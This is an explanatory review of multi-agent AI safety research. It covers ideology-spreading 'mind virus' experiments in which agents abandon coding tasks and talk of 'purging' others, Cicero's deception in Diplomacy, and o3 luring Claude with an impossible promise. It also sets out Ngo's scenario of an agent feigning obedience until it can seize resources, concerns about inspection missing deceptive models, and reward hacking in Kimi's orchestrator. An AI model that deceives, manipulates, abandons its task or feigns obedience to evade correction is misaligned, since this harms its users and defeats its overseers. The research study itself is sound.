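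*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies open persuasion. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One was instructed to spread an ideology and could only send messages. Two of the ideologies were fairly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over people). The researchers used another language model to improve the instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread the ideology best.

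Each agent kept a memory file, and a separate model judged whether the agent clearly promoted the ideology in that file. The harmless ideologies spread among agents running on nearly all the models tested. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more resistant, but note that the models also differ in other ways.

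Agents that adopted an ideology often stopped doing their jobs. One team of Claude Haiku agents dropped its coding task to plan software for translating whale calls. Some Gemini agents wrote programs to spread their ideology to other files and discussed "purging" agents who hadn't joined. Even pairs of agents that had both started without the ideology had such discussions. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and none did any real damage. The agents may have been playing along with a story, since much of what they wrote read like science fiction, but they still didn't finish the coding work.

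The ideology spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. To study longer chains, the researchers had agents meet in pairs and wiped their conversations after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. If an agent that holds the idea converts a fraction p of the agents it meets, the idea spreads exponentially once each such agent meets more than 1/p others. At a conversion rate of one in six, that means more than six others.

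Some ideas lasted for ten meetings in a row, but their content often changed because agents reworded them. A message about the rights of AI systems became a general invitation to take other minds seriously. A claim that AI depended on American civilisation became a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. The reworded messages could spread just as well as the originals.

The shape of the network matters in simpler models too. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a 1993 proof that when players interact only with their neighbours, a safe but inferior strategy, such as hunting hares in the stag hunt, can quickly take over a whole population.

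### How worried to be

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited risk. The viruses took a lot of work to produce and often failed with a different model or set-up. Agents that already had a task were harder to convert than idle ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

Anderson (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. He agrees that open persuasion is easy to counter at present, but thinks the hidden biases studied by Weckbecker and colleagues would be much harder to filter or monitor. The two experiments are compatible, because a warning about suspicious ideas helps only an agent that can recognise them, and a subliminal bias gives it nothing to recognise. But the bias faded with distance, while some of the openly spread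 ideas did not. Using different base models for different agents might block subliminal learning, though that finding is about training and may not hold for agents that only exchange messages.

Anderson also doubts that laboratory viruses resemble the ideas that would spread among working agents. Those ideas might spread without any agent promoting them. In one incident he describes, OpenAI agents justified continuing an attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it. The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested was about ideas designed to spread, and an agent might not apply it to the ordinary conduct of other agents.

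## Agents that must model people: Overcooked and Diplomacy

Nearly all the co-players so far have been other programs. An agent that works with people needs a human model, an internal way to predict what they think, want or will do. An agent trained with copies of itself tends to develop a poor human model. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in two games. In Overcooked, an agent and a person cook together for a shared score without speaking. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises.

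### Good with copies, bad with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, earning the team 20 points per soup. Each of the five kitchens is awkward in a different way. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other, in Coordination Ring they have to circle a central counter, and in Forced Coordination neither can make a soup alone.

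The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a network on each set to imitate the players. One network served as a practice partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for people in the tests.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the proxy human, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because people play more slowly than trained agents. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy human. That pair scored lower than two self-play copies but far higher than a self-play agent and the proxy, so much of the drop came from the self-play agents' habits.

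Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agents that had practised with the imitation network did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The difference was smaller than with the proxy, perhaps because people learn during a game how to work with a partner that does not adapt to them.

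The self-play agents had developed private conventions. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can go clockwise or anticlockwise, and either works if both do the same. A self-play agent usually expected one direction for each part of the job. When it met a person coming the other way, it kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, so an agent would wait for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

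Self-play agents that trained separately have the same trouble with each other. Kang, Lee and colleagues measured this in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) by training ten agents from different random starting points. The table gives average scores for self-play and for their newer method, state blocking.

| Kitchen | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, with a stranger | State blocking, with own copy | State blocking, with a stranger |
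|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

The problem grows with the number of possible conventions. In another test, four agents had to spread out to four different goals, which they can do in 4! = 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with partners they had not trained with.

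Self-play has produced champions at Go without human data, but it fails in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with a small example. In a competitive game, an agent assumes that its opponent will make the best reply, and picks a move that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well. If the partner blunders, or follows a different but equally good convention, both get 1.

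### Practising with a model of people, or with many partners

Practising with a model of human play helps only to the extent that the model is accurate. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation networks were poor, and agents trained with them started the game with wrong expectations. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation network helped only because it was erratic, which would teach an agent to cope with anything. They thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that enough variety in training might recover most of the lost performance.

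Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested variety directly at DeepMind. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each can arrive at its own conventions.
2. Save each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
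3. Freeze them all, and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random.

Because the partners never change, the new agent must do all the adapting. In tests with 114 people, it made more deliveries than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitation network. The participants also preferred it to all of them. One said that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others got "stuck".

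The unskilled partners were essential: when the researchers used only fully trained ones, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random. The result is weaker evidence against human models, because the imitation networks were trained on only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as in 2019, and better recordings might have produced a better practice partner.

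A varied population also leaves out partners with other goals, because all its members are trained to maximize the score. They differ only in how they pursue it and how well. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is quicker to make. The population learns many ways of making onion soup but none of making tomato soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts on a tomato soup, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play does what it was rewarded for and spoils the soup.

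### How much of the gap remains

Later methods are designed to produce variety instead of leaving it to chance. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains partners whose conventions differ from one another. In Coordination Ring, people scored higher with the resulting agent than the average of 3.25 achieved with an expert human partner, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). No other agent in the test beat that average.

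Kang and colleagues' state blocking penalises a practice partner for getting close to a chosen situation, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. Penalising different situations produces partners with different habits. As the table shows, the method nearly closed the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and their scores with strangers in two kitchens. In a test with 40 people, it did better than six other methods in all five kitchens, but scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. The researchers attributed this to differences in the participants' experience.

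In most of these experiments, the agents were tested in a kitchen where they had trained. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained the agent's network to predict what would happen next, which had helped Ndousse and colleagues' novice agents learn from experts. Their agent did best of the six tested with 73 people in two kitchens where it had never trained, even though four of the others, including CoMeDi, had trained in those kitchens. The participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

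The agent had also learned to distinguish between partners of different skill. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's network activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late snapshot, and the predictions became more accurate as the game went on. The agent used this information when choosing between a pot that needed one more onion and a nearer pot that needed two. With a skilled partner, it dropped its onion in the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it went to the farther pot to make sure that at least one soup got cooked.

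Varying the kitchens did not by itself prevent private conventions. In a simpler game, Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained in many environments but only with their own copies scored about half as much as the new agent when paired with strangers in unfamiliar settings. The researchers did not have people play with each other, so it is unclear how far the new agent falls short of a human partner.

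### How Cicero plans and negotiates

Overcooked players share a goal and can't talk, whereas Diplomacy players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and negotiate in pairs each turn. They then all give their orders simultaneously. A player who gets 18 centres wins outright. An army usually needs another player's support to advance, so players depend on allies who may be planning to attack them.

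Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented Cicero, Meta's agent for playing Diplomacy, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They explain that self-play with enough computing power can in principle solve any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but that this guarantee no longer holds when players need allies. Their earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly with several people, even without conversation, because it ignored what human allies expected.

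Conversation makes this harder, as Facebook's negotiating bots had shown when they drifted from English. A varied population does not solve the problem. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) points out that no population could be varied enough to cover the conventions possible in language.

The team therefore kept Cicero close to human play. On each turn, it works like this:

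1. Networks trained on human games predict what orders each player is likely to give, based on the board and the conversations.
2. A planner adjusts these predictions on the assumption that players also favour orders that serve their interests. It then chooses the best orders for Cicero.
3. For the player Cicero is talking to, the planner considers the orders that player might plausibly give and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
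4. Together, the two sets of orders form an "intent", and a language model writes a message to match.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or are strategically poor.

Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

The planner has to weigh what is strong against what is human. For each player i, it looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

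Σ πᵢ(a) Qᵢ(a) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where the sum runs over possible sets of orders a, Qᵢ(a) is the expected value of those orders given what the others will probably do, and τᵢ is the policy that imitates people. The last term is a penalty for departing from human habits, and λ sets its size. The solution is

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) exp(Qᵢ(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose a familiar set of orders, with a value of 0.5, 90% of the time and an unusual set, with a value of 0.6, 10% of the time. If λ is 1, the planner chooses the unusual orders 11% of the time, hardly more than people do. If λ is 0.1, it chooses them 23% of the time, and if λ is 0.01, nearly always. Without the penalty, the planner would always choose the orders with the higher value, however small the difference and however strange they looked to an ally. The same kind of penalty kept Cicero close to human play during its self-play training.

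The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games. To make it write messages that fit a plan, the researchers had to label each message with the orders it was about. Players lie and change their minds, so the orders they went on to give were not reliable labels. The researchers instead trained a labelling model on exchanges that appeared truthful. Experts judged sample messages in 126 situations and found 93% of the model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but no plan and 76% for one that saw neither.

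### The league games

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's opponents knew that the website took part in AI research, but nobody told them that this player was a program until the experiments were over. The reason Brown and colleagues give is that some people in earlier games without conversation had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. Cicero's score therefore shows how well it did among people who probably thought it was human, and it might have done worse if they had known.

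It is also unclear how much of Cicero's success came from talking. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games with people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents through strategy but had trouble with persuasion and deception, which the best human players have mastered.

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest with the players it talked to, because it bases its messages about the current turn on the orders it plans to give at that moment. A simple lie, such as promising support while planning an attack, goes against this design. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge a drawback: an honest message can reveal to the victim where Cicero is about to attack. The filters are meant to limit that risk, so Cicero may keep quiet about an attack.

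Park and colleagues disputed the description in their 2024 survey *AI Deception*, using Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't merely have changed its plans, because it agreed to the move with Germany before promising to help England. In another game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

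The reply about the girlfriend is easier to explain. An intent consists only of orders on the board, so it doesn't limit what Cicero says about anything else. On other subjects, the language model writes what a human player might have written.

A more serious gap is that Cicero isn't bound by its promises. It can send a message that matches its current plan, then get a better offer a minute later and recalculate. Its objective gives no weight to having made a promise, and it doesn't have to warn the other player. Its messages about later turns are also based on a prediction of what a human player would do, not on a plan that Cicero will carry out. This could explain much of the apparent treachery without any aim to deceive, though the betrayal of England is hard to explain entirely this way.

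Cicero tries to influence people even when it tells the truth. According to Brown and colleagues, one of the filters favours messages that will lead the other player to act in Cicero's interest. They acknowledge that an agent could learn to manipulate the people it talks to, and note that the same technique could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. "Largely honest" fairly describes how Cicero chooses its words about the current turn, but is misleading about how an ally could expect to be treated.

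General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without any special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) provides software for this. In one of the team's early games, described by the newsletter *Every*, OpenAI's o3 won after luring Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. The models had already been trained, so the game shows only how they behave in a contest that rewards betrayal.

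### The case for caution about human models

Researchers working on Overcooked and Diplomacy treat better models of people as progress. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that the most capable AI systems might be safer without models of people. They include models of what people prefer or approve of, as well as models of how people behave.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI models people. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and people inspect the design before building it. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows about transport but not about people. A system that also knows what inspectors like can produce designs that merely look good. If half of its designs are sound and all the sound ones pass inspection, then a design that passes is sound 91% of the time when one flawed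 design in ten also passes, but only 53% of the time when nine in ten do. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam score a weaker measure of what the student knows.

They concede that the problem remains without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the system will gradually select for designs that fool them. But they expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that models its inspectors directly.

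Modeling people also makes software errors more dangerous. A system that accurately predicts people is close to one that manipulates them with those predictions, so a small error could turn the first into the second. Accidentally reversing the sign of an objective is worse when the objective concerns human welfare than when it concerns solving puzzles. Others can also use a system's concern for people's values to threaten it.

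Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modeling people adds only a little to this risk.

They do not claim the case is decisive. A system that knows nothing about people is hard to use well, because instructions always leave out things that people care about. The agent that ruined the tomato soup is a small example. Some tasks can't be separated from people at all, such as planning a transport network for passengers.

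### What oversight teaches an agent

Keeping agents from modeling people could also mean giving up a good deal of human oversight. Judging how an agent reached its results, as well as the results themselves, should catch more problems, but the agent learns something from every correction about how people think and what they will accept. An agent trained on results alone would learn less about people, but it might come to reason in ways that nobody can follow.

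How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that works on physics would otherwise learn little about people, so feedback on its reasoning might be its main source of knowledge about them. The same feedback would add very little for a marketing agent, because it has to understand people anyway. It therefore makes sense to be more willing to use powerful AI for science and engineering than for persuasion, whatever one thinks of human models in general.

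Oversight can also be a reason to build agents that don't model people. It may be feasible to check whether a system is thinking about people at all, but it is much harder to tell whether a system that is thinking about them means to help or manipulate them. But this protection would probably not last as systems became more capable. A system that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and might learn quickly.

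Keeping an AI from developing models of humans may also be difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human writing and video. Zhang and colleagues trained their cook in such worlds without human data, but it still learned to judge how skilled its partners were. When it played with people, its estimates of their skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

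## The proposal to raise general intelligence in a simulated society

Kumar and Garrabrant saw a computer-generated world as a way to keep an AI from learning about people. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought that a rich enough world with many agents might produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that does as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. He described the idea and its dangers in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He reported no experiment, and in *Shaping safer goals*, his introduction to the series that includes this post, he calls the techniques he proposes "speculative brainstorming".

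### Skills that nobody rewarded

Agents can play Go and StarCraft extremely well without acquiring broad skills. Ngo therefore suspects it will be very hard to design a set of tasks that teaches general intelligence. An autocurriculum would automate part of this design, since the agents keep setting each other new problems. Human intelligence evolved among other humans, which Ngo considers a very good reason to take this approach seriously.

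Suppose developers put many agents in a large simulated world and reward them for gathering food. To get more than their rivals, the agents might work out the simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The developers would care far more about these skills than about the food, but the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly. Ngo therefore predicts that developers will choose rewards that matter little in themselves but make agents compete and cooperate. In hide-and-seek, a small-scale example, agents learned to use ramps even though their reward depended only on who could see whom.

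Developers usually try to make an agent safe by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour, but the two are hard to tell apart in a simulated society. For example, if one tribe drives another away from a food store, it is not clear that the behaviour is bad, because nobody outside the simulation needs the food and the contest may be teaching both tribes to plan.

Ngo expects agents to acquire motives as well as skills. Gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost every situation, so training would constantly reinforce them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that an agent with almost any goal will seek resources as a means to it. Ngo is describing an earlier stage, when training is still shaping the agent's goals and gathering resources could become a goal in itself.

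### The agent that becomes a chief executive

Ngo compares this training to human history. People evolved general abilities such as abstraction, memory and an understanding of other minds over a very long time. Evolution selected for almost none of today's jobs, yet people can learn one in a few years. An agent with the right general skills would likewise need only a little extra training (fine-tuning) to do useful work.

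Short fine-tuning sounds good for safety because it is cheap to supervise. But it may also be too short to change what the agent wants. Ngo imagines an agent that learned to value resources during its long time in the simulation. Its developers now fine-tune it to run a company, and they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. It could adapt in two ways:

- It stops valuing resources for their own sake.
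- It still values them, but realises that it will get more in the long run by acting obediently until it has more power.

Suppose the agent can take 1 unit of resources now, after which its developers will correct it, or behave well for ten years and then take 100. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, the 100 units are worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 today, so waiting is the better plan even if the agent has only a one in thirty chance of getting to take them.

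An agent that no longer wants resources and one that is waiting for a chance to take them would both run the company well. If they act identically throughout fine-tuning, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour the honest one. Ngo thinks fine-tuning is more likely to produce the agent that waits, because that requires only one new inference, whereas producing the honest agent requires removing a goal that earlier training repeatedly reinforced.

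Counting inferences is a rough way to predict what a neural network will learn. The argument also relies heavily on the comparison with people, whose biological drives survive education, and assumes that both skills and motives carry over from the simulation to office work. The hide-and-seek players' skills hardly carried over to new tasks, and most of the pricing programs' collusion disappeared when they met new rivals. But those agents were narrow, and Ngo is describing one that can generalise.

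### Rewarding obedience inside the simulation

Ngo proposes starting earlier, during the long training in the simulated world. People, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing goals. For example, an agent that has stored food might be told to give it away. Some instructions could be for things people would never want done in reality, so that the agent learns to follow instructions rather than just adopt people's preferences.

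The next table shows what the conflicting instructions are for. An agent receives 100 instructions and earns a point for each one it carries out. In the first case, 90 of them happen to bring it resources, and in the second only 50 do.

| Agent | Points if 90 bring resources | Points if 50 do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks resources and ignores instructions | 90 | 50 |
| Obeys for the sake of obeying | 100 | 100 |
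| Obeys because disobedience would cost it more | 100 | 100 |

The conflicting instructions make it much easier for training to eliminate the agent that ignores what it is told, but they don't help it distinguish between the other two agents.

Ngo wants the instructions to come clearly and directly from humans. He points out that evolution never gave people the goal of spreading their genes, probably because the idea was too abstract for their motivational systems to pick up. A direct command might be easier to learn from. He defines obedience as following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. He prefers obedience to the broader aim of doing what people want, because an agent with that aim might act before anyone asked it to.

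In September 2020 Ngo suggested a way to build obedience into the training tasks. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker shares the planner's reward but sees only the planner's short commands, so it has to pay attention to them. The instructions change, even during an episode, and each worker trains with many planners. As a result, pursuing any other goal the worker might acquire should earn less reward than obeying in at least one task. The worker might still learn to obey only other programs, so Ngo would add some training with people.

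### Obeying for the wrong reasons

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the problem in Ngo's chief executive example could also arise with obedience. Agents that first learn to protect themselves and gather resources may then learn that following instructions helps them do both, because an extra inference is easier to learn than a new basic goal. This is a case of inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on, and Hubinger said it isn't unique to Ngo's proposal.

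Ngo shared this concern but hoped that timing would make a big difference. Fine-tuning an agent to run a company might start after 99% of its training, whereas obedience training could start after 20%. He thought 99% was probably an underestimate, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. He also noted that developers can write instructions that oppose the agent's existing motives, which is much harder to do with a chief executive's work.

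The timing argument is plausible, but agents can't follow instructions until they understand some language. If they have to survive in the simulated world while they learn that language, they may already care about resources by the time anyone can tell them to give some up. The second part of Ngo's reply doesn't fully answer Hubinger either, because an agent that obeys as a means to another goal would also follow the conflicting instructions, as the table shows.

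A commenter on the post raised three further problems. The first is that a program may have to judge whether the agents have obeyed. If they are told to jump and the program rewards the longest time off the ground, they may learn to jump off cliffs or climb trees. Human judges would reduce this reward hacking, but hide-and-seek alone took several hundred million games, far more than people could watch.

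Agents might also exploit one another's obedience. If everyone obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Agents that fall for this lose food, so training favours agents that ignore any instruction not in the exact usual format. They might then ignore a real user who phrases things differently, or obey anyone who gets the format right.

Finally, agents might obey because they know disobedient agents are killed, and that reason no longer applies once they leave the simulation. Ngo accepts that his method depends on agents applying what they learned about obedience to real tasks. He thinks any safety proposal that can compete with less careful methods will probably have to rely on this kind of generalisation.

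### Cooperation with one another, and with us

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analysed a broader version of the idea. Developers would train agents in a world that rewards cooperation, honesty and corrigibility (letting people correct or stop them), and might also reward them for following human instructions. He gives hide-and-seek as an existing example of work in this direction. Before using the trained model, people would inspect it with transparency tools, which are meant to show what is happening inside a network, and with adversarial training, which involves searching for situations that make the model misbehave.

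Hubinger first asks whether the most successful behaviour in such a world would be what people want. He finds this hard to predict in any complex world with many agents, especially one as complex as the world in which humans evolved. Developers might try to isolate and reproduce whatever made humans cooperative. But even if they succeeded, the agents might cooperate with one another and not with people, much as people might not cooperate with aliens very different from them.

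In a similar small-scale case in 2024, Meulemans and colleagues trained shaping agents that cooperated with each other but kept extorting naive learners. A high score for cooperation inside the simulation would therefore be weak evidence of how the agents would treat people, unless people or good stand-ins for them had taken part.

Inspection is meant to catch a model that learned the wrong goal. If the inspectors find a problem, the developers can discard the model and start again. Hubinger, following the researcher Chris Olah, compares this to a mulligan, a free second shot in a friendly game of golf. He thinks inspection could well catch a model that openly pursues a substitute goal, such as gathering resources. He doubts that it would catch one that was actively trying to deceive the inspectors, and suggests also using the inspection tools during training to prevent deception from developing.

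### Does living among others select for honesty?

Ngo returned to the subject in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). Four of the claims are about training:

1. Multi-agent training is one of the most likely ways to build AGI. Competition provides challenges of about the right difficulty, and cooperation led humans to language and shared knowledge.
2. It is also one of the most dangerous. Competition with other people probably helped make humans deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power. An AI trained only to answer questions might be safer.
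3. Standard safety techniques won't work with it. They mostly depend on a well-designed reward, but in these worlds the reward affects behaviour in indirect ways that are hard to predict.
4. It makes new safety techniques possible, such as teaching agents the norms of a group.

Ngo thought all eight claims were worth investigating but did not believe all of them were true as stated. He specifically doubted a claim about deployment, because he had seen little convincing explanation of how interactions between many AIs could be catastrophic if each was aligned with its user. In *AGIs as collectives*, he also suggested that developers could encourage or discourage detailed communication between agents during training, and might have to choose between making each agent more intelligent and running more copies that learn to cooperate in larger groups.

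Readers disagreed about the second claim. One pointed out that honesty also evolved among people living together, so it wasn't clear that an AI trained by human feedback on its answers would be any less deceptive. Another replied that honesty evolved only because groups had ways to reward it or penalize lying. He argued that an AI trained alone among people faces no such pressure, so deception will almost certainly work better for it. He thought deception was likely to work better among AIs too, unless something in their training had the same effect as those group pressures.

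To show how narrow the conditions can be, he quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of dying. If the child has a probability r of carrying the same gene, the rescues save r/0.1 copies for every copy lost. The ratio is 5 to 1 for the carrier's own child (r = ½), 2.5 to 1 for a nephew and 1.25 to 1 for a first cousin. It falls to about 0.6 to 1 for a first cousin's child, so the gene tends to die out.

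By this measure, agents that run on the same weights have r = 1, which makes them more closely related than siblings, while people share no weights with them. Reinforcement learning doesn't select genes, but a shared reward has a similar effect because an agent gains when its teammates do. Such training could make agents honest with one another and leave them no reason to be honest with people, which is the same worry Hubinger has about cooperation.

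The small experiments suggest that the number of agents matters less than how their rewards are related. Signalling agents with a shared reward developed informative codes. Facebook's negotiating bots, whose goals partly conflicted, learned to feign interest in things they didn't want. A simulated society in which agents competed for food and also formed coalitions would probably reward them for being honest with some listeners and deceiving others.

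By 2022 Ngo was instead recommending that researchers first solve the problem for a single agent, "without relying on any messy multi-agent dynamics", as he told Daniel Filan in an interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He expected many copies of an aligned AGI to be aligned too. Anderson disputes that kind of inference in his review of recent incidents. He argues that a group may not be corrigible even if its members are, or may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has alone.

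### Worlds that the agents take for real

An agent that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes keeping agents from finding out. They would grow up in a simulated world, or "simbox", with no computers and no words for computation or simulation. Human judges would score how well the agents treated one another and could also examine the agents' thoughts. The agents would not receive the scores as rewards, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

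Magic would replace technology in these worlds as something that clever agents could discover and powerful ones could misuse. In Cannell's example of a final test, one agent has gained power over everyone else. It can either give up its own life to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or keep power for itself to their detriment. Afterwards, the judges could copy the other agents out of their simulations and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

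Cannell wants to test designs that would begin by seeking control over their own future, which he thinks any general learner needs. As they came to understand others, their goals would shift towards helping those others get what they want. His proposal therefore depends on the detailed models of other minds that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

Cannell expects religion to cause more trouble than escape attempts. An agent that believes in divine judgement may behave well to earn a reward after death, so the judges can't tell whether it cares about anyone. Many human societies have arrived at such beliefs independently. He suggests giving the simulated worlds religions without judgement, or with judgement on grounds unrelated to good behaviour, as in the Aztec belief in a paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism, which shows little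 concern with an afterlife.

The main objection is that the agent people end up using is not the one that passed the tests. Cannell's tests mostly evaluate an agent's design, meaning its network and how it learns. Once a design passes, developers train it again outside the simbox, with access to modern knowledge. Cannell counts the low cost of this single extra run as an advantage. But the new agent will know about computers, laboratories and tests, and may behave differently as a result. The tests could still expose a design that turns out selfish even in a simple world, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a design will stay kind in a world it understands far better.

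### General ability came from text

Ngo noted in his 2020 post that GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, came closer than any other AI to his picture of long general training followed by a little fine-tuning. He wasn't sure it made sense to say that GPT-3 had motives. It had learned by predicting text, without any simulated society.

Hubinger had seen why predicting text might work better than training agents in a complex simulated world. It takes much less compute, because the agents have to generate their own experience and learn little from each piece of it. He thought it an open question whether developers would need reinforcement learning to get an AI that pursues goals, since imitating people, who already pursue goals, might be enough. Cannell, by contrast, thought in 2022 that transformers, the networks behind language models, were unlikely to scale to AGI in their existing form.

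General-purpose models first came from predicting human text. Developers later added reinforcement learning, and then began training such models alongside one another. The forecast that general ability would emerge from a simulated society was wrong about how models would acquire it, but the comparison with human evolution still has some merit. People developed language and shared knowledge by living together, and the models could learn from what people had written without repeating that history.

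This order of training weakens Ngo's argument about motives. Predicting text doesn't reward a model for gathering resources, though the text it learns from describes people who gather them. If agents now compete or cooperate only late in training, Ngo's reasoning suggests that this should change their basic motives less than a lifetime in a simulated society would. How much less depends on how long the late training lasts and how strongly it rewards competition or cooperation.

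The agents also start with far more knowledge than Ngo or Cannell planned for. They already understand instructions in ordinary language, which removes one difficulty with training them to obey. But they have also been trained on text about simulations, safety tests and AIs that deceive their makers, so developers can no longer count on the ignorance that Cannell's tests require.

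## Training language models as teammates and rivals

A language model that joins multi-agent training can already read, plan and follow instructions. The training mostly teaches it to use those abilities with or against other agents. Some developers reward the agents as a team, and others make them compete. Either way, the agents can also learn unintended habits from the reward.

### One leader and many subagents

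Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can run as an "agent swarm". One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and starts subagents to work on them at the same time. To find the founders of 20 companies, a single agent would look them up one after another, and its old search results would gradually fill the limited text it can consider at once. An orchestrator can give five companies to each of four subagents and read only their answers.

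The orchestrator has to learn when splitting a task is worthwhile. In the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term is a bonus for starting subagents, because without it an orchestrator tends to do everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage reward hacking, since the orchestrator could earn it by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. The middle term therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

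To encourage speed, Moonshot limits the number of "critical steps", which are the steps that have to happen one after another:

Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

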